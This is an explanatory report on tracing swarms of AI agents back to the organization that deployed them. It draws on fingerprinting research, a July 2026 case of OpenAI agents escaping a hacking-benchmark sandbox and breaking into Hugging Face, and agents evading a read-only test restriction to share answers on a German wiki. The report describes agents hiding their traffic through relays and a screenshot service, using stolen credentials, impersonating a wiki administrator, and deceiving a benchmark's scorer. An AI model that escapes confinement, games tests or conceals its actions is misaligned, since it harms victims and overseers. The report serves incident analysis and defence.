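# Attributing distributed AI agent traffic to the organization that deployed it

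## What it means to attribute agent traffic to a deployer

Attributing AI agent traffic means linking the activity a victim observed to the agents' deployer, with a stated degree of confidence. The victim is the party whose site, system or data the traffic harms or burdens. The deployer is the organization or person that runs the agents and could stop them. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions such as browsing, running code or sending requests. Many agents acting at the same time on related tasks form a swarm, whether or not anyone meant them to coordinate.

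All automated traffic raises the problem of attribution. Semafor's *Mysterious wave of bot traffic sweeps the web* (February 2026) described sudden spikes in visits from addresses in Lanzhou, China, some of them routed through Singapore. The two cities accounted for a fifth of all traffic to US government websites over three months. The report concerned bots in general, but the owner of a site visited by a swarm of AI agents is in much the same position, and can count the visits and map their locations without being able to tell who is responsible for them.

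### What the victim can see

A web server records the source address of every request, which is the number it replies to. This address identifies the last machine on the route to the server. A deployer cannot simply invent an address, because the reply would not reach it, but it can easily use somebody else's. A residential proxy relays traffic through home internet connections, so the site records a household's address. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six agent products to their own test sites and logged how each arrived. The cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern used 35 and 34 different networks respectively, which matched the residential proxies both companies advertise. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent always used a single network. Agents running on a person's own computer used that person's address.

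Each IP address belongs to a network, such as a home internet provider or a cloud company. Public registers identify the network fairly reliably, but they do not list its customers. A deployer can also move to another network for no more than the price of a new server or a proxy subscription.

The user-agent string is a short text in which the visiting software gives its name and version. It is the most common form of self-identification, meaning any claim of identity that the traffic itself carries, and a deployer can change it with one line of configuration. Fayolle and colleagues detected a false browser version in one crawler's user-agent string because the browser's scripting interface reported a different version.

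The connection fingerprint is harder to alter. Before an encrypted connection opens, the visitor's software sends a list of the encryption methods and options it supports, whose contents and order vary by program. The victim can use this list to identify the type of software, and sometimes the type of machine. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared six agents in *Whose Agent Are You?* and found that the clearest difference in these lists, the order of preferred ciphers, probably depended on whether the host computer had hardware support for a particular cipher. They judge that this layer would take the most work to fake, since the deployer would have to rebuild part of the browser. They did not test any disguise, so the ranking is an informed estimate.

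An agent acts, waits for its language model and acts again, and the timing of its requests reflects this cycle. Kang and colleagues could tell agents, people and older crawlers apart in 86 percent of cases using only timing over a complete visit. The first few requests were of very little help in telling them apart. Artificial delays would blur the pattern, with moderate drawbacks.

Mouse movements, keystrokes and scrolling are the best signals for telling agents apart, but a site must run a script to record them. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) tested seven browsing agents and found that behaviour on the page distinguished them from people and from one another, while browser settings were of limited use when several agents shared them. The classifier in *Known By Their Actions* (2026) used only on-page actions to recognise which of 14 language models was driving an agent, and scored up to 96 percent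 on a standard measure of accuracy. Imitating a person closely enough to defeat such a classifier takes considerable effort.

The last type of evidence is the content that the agent searches for, submits or posts. A recurring phrase or a signed name may point directly to a deployer's project, but it may also be false because anyone can write it.

Fayolle and colleagues identified the right tool 60 percent of the time from address data, 45 percent from the connection fingerprint, 93 percent from browser data and 99 percent from all of them combined. But their classifier only had to pick from a short list of tools it had been trained on. Kang and colleagues call this kind of result "attribution", but it doesn't identify the deployer, since anyone can run a tool like Browser Use. Network data sometimes fail even to identify the tool. Kang and colleagues' classifier never recognised Google's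 Gemini agent from its connection fingerprint or from its request headers, because it looked almost the same as Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents.

### The parties behind one request

Suppose a company called Larkfield runs a price-comparison app, and a customer asks the app for the cheapest dishwasher. Larkfield's agents run on a server rented from a cloud host. They call another firm's language model, decide which shops to check, and send their requests through a residential proxy. Someone at Larkfield has set the retry limit wrongly, and two hundred agents reload the pages of one small appliance shop until the site stops responding.

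Larkfield is the deployer. The firm that supplies the language model is the model vendor. A vendor can also be the deployer, as when ChatGPT Agent visits a site, since OpenAI both supplies the model and runs the agent. The cloud host owns the server, and the proxy service owns the route. The end user is the customer who wanted a dishwasher, who started the task but does not know the shop exists. Several of these parties could interrupt the agents. The vendor could close Larkfield's account, and the host could switch off the machine. But only Larkfield can correct the retry limit and keep the rest of the service running.

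*The 2025 AI Agent Index (2026)*, a survey of 30 prominent agent products, found that most of them depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and that control is split between the model's maker, the platform and the business that configures the agent. On platforms such as HubSpot's, where a business assembles an agent from templates, neither the platform nor the business fully controls or sees what the other contributed. Either one may therefore truthfully tell a victim that the other made the decision that caused the harm.

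### The ladder of attribution

Security researchers have long divided attribution into levels. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin's essay for the Hoover Institution, separates three: the machine an intrusion came from, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. With an agent, nobody presses the keys, and what a victim most needs to know lies between the machine and the responsible party, so five levels suit agent traffic better.

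| Rung | In the Larkfield case | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | A home router that relayed the request, and behind it Larkfield's rented server | The shop has the router's address; the proxy service has the server's |
| Network | The household's internet provider, and behind it the cloud host | Public registers, for any address already in hand |
| Customer account | Larkfield's accounts with the proxy service, the cloud host and the model vendor | Each of those three companies, separately |
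| Organization | Larkfield | The same companies, if the account details are true |
| Responsible person | The engineer who set the retry limit, or a manager who approved it | Larkfield |

A victim's own evidence normally identifies only the network the traffic came from. Going further requires somebody else's records. In the ordinary case Lin describes, investigators look up the address, find the internet provider and subpoena the subscriber's name. The provider may have deleted its logs by then, or may have shared one address among many customers. In Lin's invented scenario, the subpoena produces the name of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas whose computer an intruder in Greece had taken over. With residential proxies, the appliance shop could likewise follow the procedure perfectly and reach a household that knows nothing about Larkfield.

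Attribution can also succeed at one level and fail at the next. Lin recounts how the security company Mandiant, in a 2013 report on a Chinese espionage group, traced machines, profiled several individuals and named a unit of the Chinese army with high confidence, but remained unsure of the individuals' real names. Not knowing those names would matter little for stopping a swarm, since identifying an organization that can be contacted is usually enough.

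### Who holds which half of the evidence

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) argues that the core problem is a split between two sets of records. The victim has a record of the agent's actions, including the requests, the messages, the damage and the time of each. The model vendor has its model's input and output text, with a timestamp, session and customer account, but cannot see what the agent then did in the outside world. The shop therefore knows that something reloaded its dishwasher page forty thousand times, while the vendor knows that Larkfield's account was one of many that were busy that afternoon.

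The cloud host is in a similar position. It knows who pays for the server and how much traffic leaves it, but has little reason to think any of that traffic is harmful. A complaint that gives only an address and a time may not be enough to link the harm to an account. Chocron and colleagues propose making this link with canaries, which are distinctive pieces of content that an authorized party places where the agent will read them. The vendor then searches its logs for the canaries.

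The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters are public, and use it without oversight by its developer. A deployer that runs such a model on its own hardware has no account with a model vendor, so the victim has to rely on hosts, proxies and internet providers to identify the deployer.

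Chocron and colleagues concede that investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, payment trails and legal process. But they argue that investigators can't keep up, because each case needs a separate investigation across several organizations, while agents can produce incidents at machine speed.

### Detection, blocking and legal responsibility

Detecting that a visitor is an agent is simpler than identifying who deployed it, but still hard in practice. In Wang's test, bot detection from Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from unwanted traffic, recognised one of the seven agents, and Wang's own system recognised all seven. Neither result would have shown a site owner who had deployed the agents.

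Blocking traffic does not require knowing who deployed the agents either. The appliance shop can refuse every request that matches a pattern, and its pages will load again. But the agents keep running and may return from new addresses or move on to another shop. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, contained an intrusion in July 2026 although nothing in the attack traffic identified OpenAI as the source.

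Legal responsibility is decided after attribution, under separate rules. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls the link between an AI's action and a human principal "thin identity", and compares it to the rules that require banks to know their customers. It argues that the principal must be found before a court can hold anyone liable, and that the court may still decide nobody is. In its hypothetical example, a household lets an assistant improve its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies, and the result is unauthorized use of a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and every surviving service reports that it stayed within its instructions. With a perfect record of who deployed each agent, the contractor would have known at once whom to ask to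 stop, but a judge would still have had to decide who, if anyone, was liable.

### Three kinds of deployer

How far up the ladder a victim gets depends heavily on what the deployer wants.

Some deployers deliberately make their agents recognisable. Of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, seven had published, stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a site can check visitors against. One, ChatGPT Agent, also signed its requests cryptographically.

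A careless deployer isn't trying to hide, but has done nothing to make itself identifiable. Larkfield is one example. Another is the operator of an agent that picks up a hostile instruction from a web page and starts copying out data, one of several such cases that Chocron and colleagues describe. This kind of deployer may not know that anything is wrong, and would probably stop the agents within minutes of a phone call. Older work on attribution contains little about such deployers. Lin notes that the question of attribution usually arises only after investigators have found foul play, and sets accidental misbehaviour aside.

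The third kind, the hiding deployer, expects someone to try to identify it and spends money and effort to stop them. False account details, stolen credentials and chains of relays all make identification harder.

Victims can easily misjudge a deployer's intentions from its traffic. Six products in the *Index* used browser-like user-agent strings together with residential or local addresses, which makes them resemble ordinary visitors. Fayolle and colleagues ran their agents with default settings, and two still arrived through dozens of networks. A careless company that buys such a product hides unintentionally, and its traffic looks much like a criminal's to the shop receiving it.

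### Time, confidence and the cost of a wrong name

We can compare ways of finding a deployer on three measures. One is time to attribution, which runs from the first harmful request until the victim can name the deployer. A swarm can exhaust a small site's resources in an afternoon, so identifying the deployer after six weeks of legal process may help with a lawsuit but will be too late to save the site.

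Confidence is the degree of belief that the evidence supports. *AI Agent Identification*, documentation from the bot-protection vendor DataDome, rates the strength of cryptographic signatures and verified address lists as high, attribution by network and fingerprints taken in the visitor's browser as medium, and fingerprints taken on the server as low. These ratings apply to identifying the agent product, so confidence about who deployed it will often be lower when anyone can run that product.

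Naming the wrong party mostly harms that party, which may lose access, customers or reputation. A dispute from August 2025 shows how the mistake could arise. Writing for Cloudflare in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues accused the AI search company Perplexity of sending three to six million requests a day that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser and came from changing addresses and networks. They had set up new, unlisted websites that barred all crawlers, asked Perplexity about them and received detailed answers. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, Perplexity replied that the millions of requests belonged to BrowserBase, a cloud browser service with other customers, and that fewer than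 45,000 a day were its own.

The unlisted websites are good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages it had been told not to fetch. They are much weaker evidence for the daily total, which relied on a fingerprint that Corral and colleagues describe only as a combination of machine learning and network signals. If the traffic came from a shared browser service, the same fingerprint could also match traffic from many of that service's other customers. Cloudflare did not have BrowserBase's account records, which could have settled which traffic was Perplexity's.

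## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents deployed by OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems, and the agents had escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without finding out who was responsible. OpenAI later began to investigate what it thought was an internal problem, and neither company realised until 20 July that they were investigating the same event.

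### From intrusion to disclosure

Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to the extracts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the first action the company recovered occurred at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, four and a half days later.

The agents spent the first two of those days outside Hugging Face. A customer of the cloud company Modal Labs had left an application open to the internet, and the agents took it over and used it as a base. They uploaded a rigged dataset to Hugging Face, and when a production server processed it, the server returned its own configuration. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI dates this first leak of Hugging Face's secrets to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production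 machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on Thursday 16 July and wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". This most likely means Monday 13 July, when the recovered actions end. The company's monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and staff learned of the break-in when several weak signals turned out to be related. The intruder had moved through the company's systems over the weekend. Hugging Face listed among its fixes that a serious alert would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so some weekend signals had probably gone unread.

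Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. In its disclosure, the company attributed the breach to "an autonomous agent framework" and said the language model behind it was "still not known". On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the breach to an agent framework.

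### What Hugging Face could infer

Hugging Face had an unusually good record of the intrusion. While stopping it, the company retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the hijacked application at Modal. It matched these with records from its own platform and reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Few victims will be able to read an intruder's logs, and their own server logs alone would show far less.

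noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day. The busiest was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or one every eleven seconds around the clock. A skilled person could keep up that pace for a few minutes. To keep it up all day, while testing thousands of paths that mostly failed, takes software or a large team working in shifts. The agents also worked in short-lived sandboxes, temporary computing environments that each started empty, and rebuilt their tools every time. This was good evidence of automation.

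Hugging Face also judged that the framework appeared to be built on a "security-research harness". A harness is the software around a language model that gives it tools and keeps it working on a task. The guess was close, since OpenAI's agents were taking a security test called ExploitGym, but many people use such harnesses, including criminals.

Hugging Face could not identify the model behind the intrusion. In its disclosure, it considered whether the model was a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight one without any. In fact, OpenAI was running its own models internally, one of them unreleased, and had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks.

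Hugging Face also could not count the agents. In its timeline of 27 July, it still wrote of "an autonomous AI agent". Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that the research group METR later found that 1,206 agents had exchanged messages inside OpenAI and that more than 700 took part in the attack. To the victim, hundreds of agents sharing tools and credentials could look like one agent that kept restarting.

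Nothing in the 16 July disclosure pointed to a customer account or an organization. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, posted that his company had suspected a frontier lab (one of the few companies that build the most advanced models) "given the sophistication of the agent". Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* quotes the post. The disclosure does not mention this suspicion, and Delangue voiced it publicly only after the answer was known, so it deserves little weight. Even if correct, it would have left several labs and all their customers as possible sources.

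The data the agents took was a better clue. The only customer content they accessed was a set of solutions to ExploitGym and its parent project, CyberGym, stored in five datasets. Answers to an AI benchmark are of little use to an ordinary thief but obviously useful to someone whose agents are taking the test. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the hijacked application also had ties to CyberGym. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that the agents had made every destructive call to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. That precaution is evidence against sabotage, but it does not rule out a cautious thief.

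It is unclear when Hugging Face put these facts together. On 16 July it mentioned only "a limited set of internal datasets". Slow analysis was probably not the obstacle, because Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to finish in hours what it said would usually take days. It had switched to GLM-5.2 after commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's, refused much of the forensic work because the logs were full of attack commands.

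### Why the addresses led to other people

Hugging Face could have traced the traffic step by step from its source address and still identified the wrong party. The machine was a container, a sealed-off workspace on a shared server. The network belonged to Modal, the company hosting the container, and the customer account belonged to somebody connected with CyberGym. That customer was also a victim. Modal's platform had not been compromised, but the customer had published an application that anyone could reach.

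The agents also used services other than this application. OpenAI (2026), in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, reported that its models had entered four accounts on four outside services with credentials exposed on the internet. The models used one account as a relay and staging area and another to store data, and only read from the other two. They also used public websites for sharing code, capturing web requests and taking screenshots.

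The screenshot service could hide the source thoroughly. The agents wrote a small web page containing a script, packed the whole page into a very long web address, and asked the service for a picture of that address. The service's browser opened the page and ran the script, which fetched data from Hugging Face and displayed it. The agents then read the data from the picture. In a case like this, the IP address that reaches Hugging Face belongs to a screenshot company whose staff know nothing about the intrusion.

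Hugging Face's account records were no more helpful. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. A token works like a password, so anything an agent uploaded with one would appear under the name of the user who had carelessly published that token. On 12 July the agents used a stolen key to connect the container at Modal to Hugging Face's private company network, and after that some of their traffic came from inside the network.

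The agents worked hard at concealment, but nearly all of that effort went into fooling the benchmark's automatic scorer, according to statements by METR and another research group, Redwood Research, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The relays were useful mainly because the agents had no ordinary internet connection, though a criminal group might build the same arrangement to avoid arrest. OpenAI itself was not trying to hide and did not know there was anything to hide, so it was a careless deployer whose traffic looked like that of an evasive one.

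### OpenAI's separate investigation

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew at the time that OpenAI had deployed the agents that broke in.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages to the agents. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began shutting down the active runs at 17:37. According to OpenAI, nothing at that point suggested a link with Hugging Face.

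Responders found the link in the agents' storage. A file the agents had left with an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, led responders to the account the agents had been using as a staging area. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts the same events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, and says this reply was when OpenAI realized that the two incidents were one.

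Two shared credentials would have been fairly weak evidence alone, because the agents had collected some of their credentials from public places where others could find them too. OpenAI wrote only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident. But Hugging Face had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. An outsider would have little reason to use the name of an internal OpenAI server, and the shared staging account tied both sets of files to one campaign. OpenAI could then check its own logs, which gave more confidence in the attribution than a victim is likely to reach alone.

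OpenAI published its account on 21 July, writing that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is accurate for the alert of 19 July but omits how Hugging Face's reply helped connect the two cases. The Record noticed that the companies' first accounts of the break-in differed materially. Each company had started with the part it knew best, so OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. The later reports reconcile these accounts, since the agents used both stolen credentials and flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets.

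Outside checks on this stage are limited. Redwood Research says its review with METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's investigation. The account of 17 to 20 July therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, with some support from Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and unnamed people who spoke to Reuters.

### The dates compared

| Date in July | Step | Days since the previous step | Days since 9 July |
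|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | First recovered action, at the application on Modal | – | 0 |
| 11 | Agents obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| 13 | Last recovered action | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, source unknown | 3 | 7 |
| 17 | OpenAI makes contact as a customer | 1 | 8 |
| 19 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert | 2 | 10 |
| 20 | The companies connect their investigations | 1 | 11 |
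| 21 | OpenAI names itself publicly | 1 | 12 |

Nine days after its secrets first leaked, Hugging Face learned which organization had deployed the agents. By then, the agents had been gone from its systems for seven days.

The accounts give different starting dates, mostly because they describe different events. OpenAI's agents had found a way onto the internet through Artifactory by 26 May and regained access on 8 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the server. In Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), two unnamed people put the attempted escape around 9 July, and Wolf dated the intrusion at Hugging Face itself to 11 to 13 July. The gap is smaller for the application at Modal, where Hugging Face's record begins at 02:28 on 9 July, six hours before OpenAI's first entry for agents running code on it. Hugging Face also counted submissions to the benchmark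 as actions, which may explain the difference.

The dates given for the companies' first contact are harder to reconcile. OpenAI dates it to 17 July, and Willison lists the same conversation under 16 July. Reuters reported that the companies first communicated about the hack "on or around July 20", but its sources may have been counting only the conversation about OpenAI's role. Fox Business shortened this to say that the companies did not communicate at all until 20 July, which OpenAI's report contradicts.

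Reuters also reported that OpenAI staff found signs of the escape in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, whereas OpenAI's technical report begins with the alert on the 19th. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked what they were. In both accounts, OpenAI did not recognise its part before Hugging Face's disclosure.

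### Who could have supplied the name

OpenAI had the decisive record before the intrusion began. On 8 July its agents were posting requests for Hugging Face material on a makeshift message board inside Artifactory, and on 10 July they posted the 14 tokens there. Nobody who could have acted read these posts. OpenAI had opened a security incident on 5 July after the agents overloaded the server, but Muncaster reports that the response team did not know the message board existed. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

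The best missed opportunity to connect the two investigations came on 17 July. Hugging Face's disclosure had included no indicators, which are traces such as hostnames and account names that other companies can search for in their own systems. If Hugging Face had given OpenAI the Artifactory hostname or the staging account's name that day, OpenAI could have searched for it and linked the investigations three days sooner. Hugging Face may not have found either by then, though. It also had no particular reason to send evidence to OpenAI, a worried customer, and OpenAI had no reason to suspect itself.

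Hugging Face could have questioned several other parties. Modal could have identified the owner of the hijacked application, and any connection logs that Modal or the owner kept might have led back towards OpenAI, or only to another relay. Organization 1 was in a similar position with the staging account. Hugging Face could also have asked CyberGym's maintainers which labs were running ExploitGym that week. This was probably the shortest route, because it relied on the agents' purpose and did not require tracing traffic through the relays. At best, it would have produced a list of candidates, since a lab can run a benchmark without telling its authors.

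Hugging Face could also have asked the large model vendors to search their records for traces of the attack. Delangue later told Fortune (2026) that labs could "analyze the agent logs and traces", and called this basic monitoring. But a vendor would naturally start with its customers' accounts, and the relevant records were in OpenAI's research systems. A search for canaries would have the same limit unless it also covered the vendor's internal agents.

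The FBI can compel companies to hand over records. Reuters reported that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the hack. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened an investigation, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the FBI helped identify OpenAI.

OpenAI was identified this early partly by luck. New activity inside its own systems, unrelated to Hugging Face, triggered the alert on 19 July, six days after the agents last accessed Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would have had no new alert to investigate, and Hugging Face would have had to work out which company to ask.

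## How outside researchers traced the German wiki agents

The Hugging Face case was solved using OpenAI's own files. In a second case, four outside researchers used only public records to identify OpenAI as the deployer. The agents had posted on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, for about a month in May and June 2026. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and by the next day OpenAI had confirmed the agents were its own.

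*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents taking a timed test. Each agent had to answer a series of questions, usually five, by looking up facts on the web. The test allowed the agents to read web pages but not to post anything. They found a way around this restriction and shared answers on the wiki. The researchers believe this swarm was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

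### How the search began

After the Hugging Face attack, the researchers wanted to know whether other agents had left traces on the public internet, though no victim had asked for help. They started by considering what a confined agent could do. An agent that can only request pages can still leave a message on a site where a page request can change the page.

The researchers next asked Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which kinds of software behave this way (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). The answer included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. When they asked for well-known examples, the second wiki listed was UseModWiki, a program more than twenty years old. DseWiki appears to run on a version of it. The researchers found the posts in late August.

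This method can find only agents that used such sites. The researchers also started from an incident that OpenAI had caused, so they had a reason to suspect OpenAI before they read any of the posts.

### Why the evidence survived

DseWiki is 25 years old and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Thousands of new edits were therefore easy to see, and almost no human activity was mixed in with them.

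The wiki also keeps a history of its pages, including every edit longer than 64 characters. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June, took them for spam and began deleting them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) recounts that the deletions hid the pages but left most of their text in the history, which the researchers used to rebuild them. Some short messages are permanently lost.

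The site publishes its visitors' IP addresses, which most site owners log but keep private. Outsiders could therefore see which addresses had edited the wiki and which had only read it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first edit |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents make their first successful edit on DseWiki | 0 |
| 2 June | A moderator notices and starts deleting | 9 |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week | 23 |
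| 21 June | Addresses linked to OpenAI first visit the wiki | 28 |
| 22 June | The edits stop | 29 |
| 26 June | 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visit | 33 |
| 1–2 July | A last burst of edits, on a different topic | 38–39 |
| 4 September | The researchers publish | 103 |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms its role in a public post | 104 |

Like most victims, the researchers could not see the models' written reasoning. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) notes that some of their conclusions were therefore educated guesses, including that the agents came from OpenAI.

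### The evidence against OpenAI

The agents signed their posts with about 3,700 different names. Seetharaman and Satter write in the Reuters report *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half of the agents chose names suggesting a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". But anyone can type any name into a wiki, and in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that from 26 May some of the agents' edits carried the name of an administrator of the wiki's host site. One account copied the administrator's username but replaced the Latin "e" with a Cyrillic letter that looks nearly identical.

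A hoax is unlikely because the hoaxer would have had to write thousands of posts on a site that almost nobody read, months before anyone was looking for them. An explanation more plausible than a hoax is that another company deployed the agents using OpenAI's models. The agents might well call themselves OpenAI agents even if OpenAI had only supplied the model.

By the researchers' count, about 98.5 percent of some 17,000 edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. The rest included addresses at two other cloud companies and on Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Such a large share from one cloud suggests a single deployer, or a few, and makes a crowd of hobbyists working from home very unlikely. But Azure has many customers, including companies that use OpenAI's models through it. The researchers had traced the edits to a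 network, but the next step was to identify the customer account, and Microsoft held that information.

The posts are better evidence that the deployer was testing or training a model. In one example, an agent had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for its first question, then a break of about 43 minutes before the next. An AI developer, or an outside company that builds tests for AI developers, has a reason to impose a timetable like that, but an ordinary customer who wants an answer does not.

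The researchers also found page fetches from addresses that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT-User, the name under which ChatGPT visits web pages. These requests almost certainly came from OpenAI's systems, but that does not make OpenAI responsible for them. According to OpenAI's documentation for site owners, ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user's question requires it and does not crawl the web automatically. The moderator could have triggered one of these fetches by asking ChatGPT what the strange posts meant.

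The researchers attribute the visits that began on 21 June to people at OpenAI, and place 30 percent of that group's activity on 26 June. One employee might come across an old German wiki by accident, but visits from 33 addresses in one day mean that people at the company were discussing it. Those people could, however, have been investigating a customer, or a stranger using OpenAI's name.

The edits stopped on 22 June, after agents had posted on 26 of the previous 30 days. Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI probably intervened. The timing is consistent with that, but the edits could also have stopped because a test ended, and OpenAI could have stopped a customer's agents by closing the customer's account. There were more edits on 1 and 2 July, so either any intervention missed some agents or a new run had begun.

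### Combining the evidence

None of these items is conclusive, so the case depends on how they combine. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of one item. It is the probability of seeing the item if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis before seeing the item by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

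Suppose an investigator initially gives OpenAI a 10 percent chance of being the deployer, an outside customer using OpenAI's models 30 percent, and anybody else 60 percent. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative, not measured. The first three columns of figures give the probability of each item if that column's deployer were responsible. The last column divides the figure for OpenAI by the weighted average of the other two.

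| Item | OpenAI | Customer of OpenAI | Anybody else | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names mentioning OpenAI | 60% | 30% | 3% | 5 |
| Edits from Azure | 60% | 40% | 10% | 3 |
| ChatGPT-User fetches | 80% | 80% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Visits from OpenAI | 80% | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| Sudden stop | 50% | 40% | 5% | 3 |

The quick method is to multiply the five ratios, which gives 405. The starting odds on OpenAI were 1 to 9, so the new odds are 45 to 1, a probability of about 98 percent.

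That answer is far too confident. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the items are independent of one another both when OpenAI was the deployer and when it wasn't. But if an outside customer was running OpenAI's models, all five items become more likely. The agents would be more likely to use OpenAI's name and run on Azure, OpenAI's staff would be more likely to investigate, and the agents would be more likely to stop soon afterwards.

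A sounder calculation treats the three possibilities separately and multiplies down each column. The chance of seeing all five items is 11.52 percent if OpenAI was the deployer, 1.152 percent if a customer was, and 0.0003 percent if anybody else was. Weighting these by the starting chances gives a 77 percent probability that the deployer was OpenAI, with nearly all of the remaining 23 percent going to a customer. Together, the five items have a likelihood ratio of 30.

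The quick method goes wrong because every item is strong evidence against "anybody else", so multiplying them counts the exclusion of the same group five times. The items are much worse at separating OpenAI from its customers, and in this example the ChatGPT-User fetches don't separate them at all.

Even 77 percent is probably a little too high. The sounder calculation still treats the visits and the stop as independent within each column, but staff who found the posts would presumably try to stop them. An investigator could avoid this problem by treating "OpenAI visited and the edits stopped the next day" as one item.

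More evidence of the same type would add little. Evidence that a customer would be unlikely to produce would help more. If the timed questions were four times as likely to come from OpenAI as from a customer, the 77 percent estimate would rise to 93 percent. Microsoft's record of who was paying for the machines could have been stronger evidence than all five items together.

### OpenAI's response

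Before publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told Seetharaman and Satter that the company could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen. Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the full text. After publication, OpenAI confirmed to Ars Technica that the agents were its own, and it confirmed its role again in a post on X on 5 September. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly.

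Constantin points out that OpenAI has signed a European Union code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages does not fit easily into either category. A deployer could therefore know that its agents had burdened someone else's site and have no clear duty under the code to report it.

It is unclear who at OpenAI knew about the incident, and when. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks before 4 September and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said some investigators wanted to look more widely at what the company's agents had been doing, but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. The spokesperson replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false."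 Willison calls this denial "quite narrow", and it does not address whether anyone outside the legal team resisted.

The visitor log supports part of the anonymous account. Now that OpenAI has confirmed the agents were its own, the June visits are strong evidence that some of its staff knew about the posts more than two months before the public did. The log cannot show whether those staff told senior officials or what anyone decided to do about the posts.

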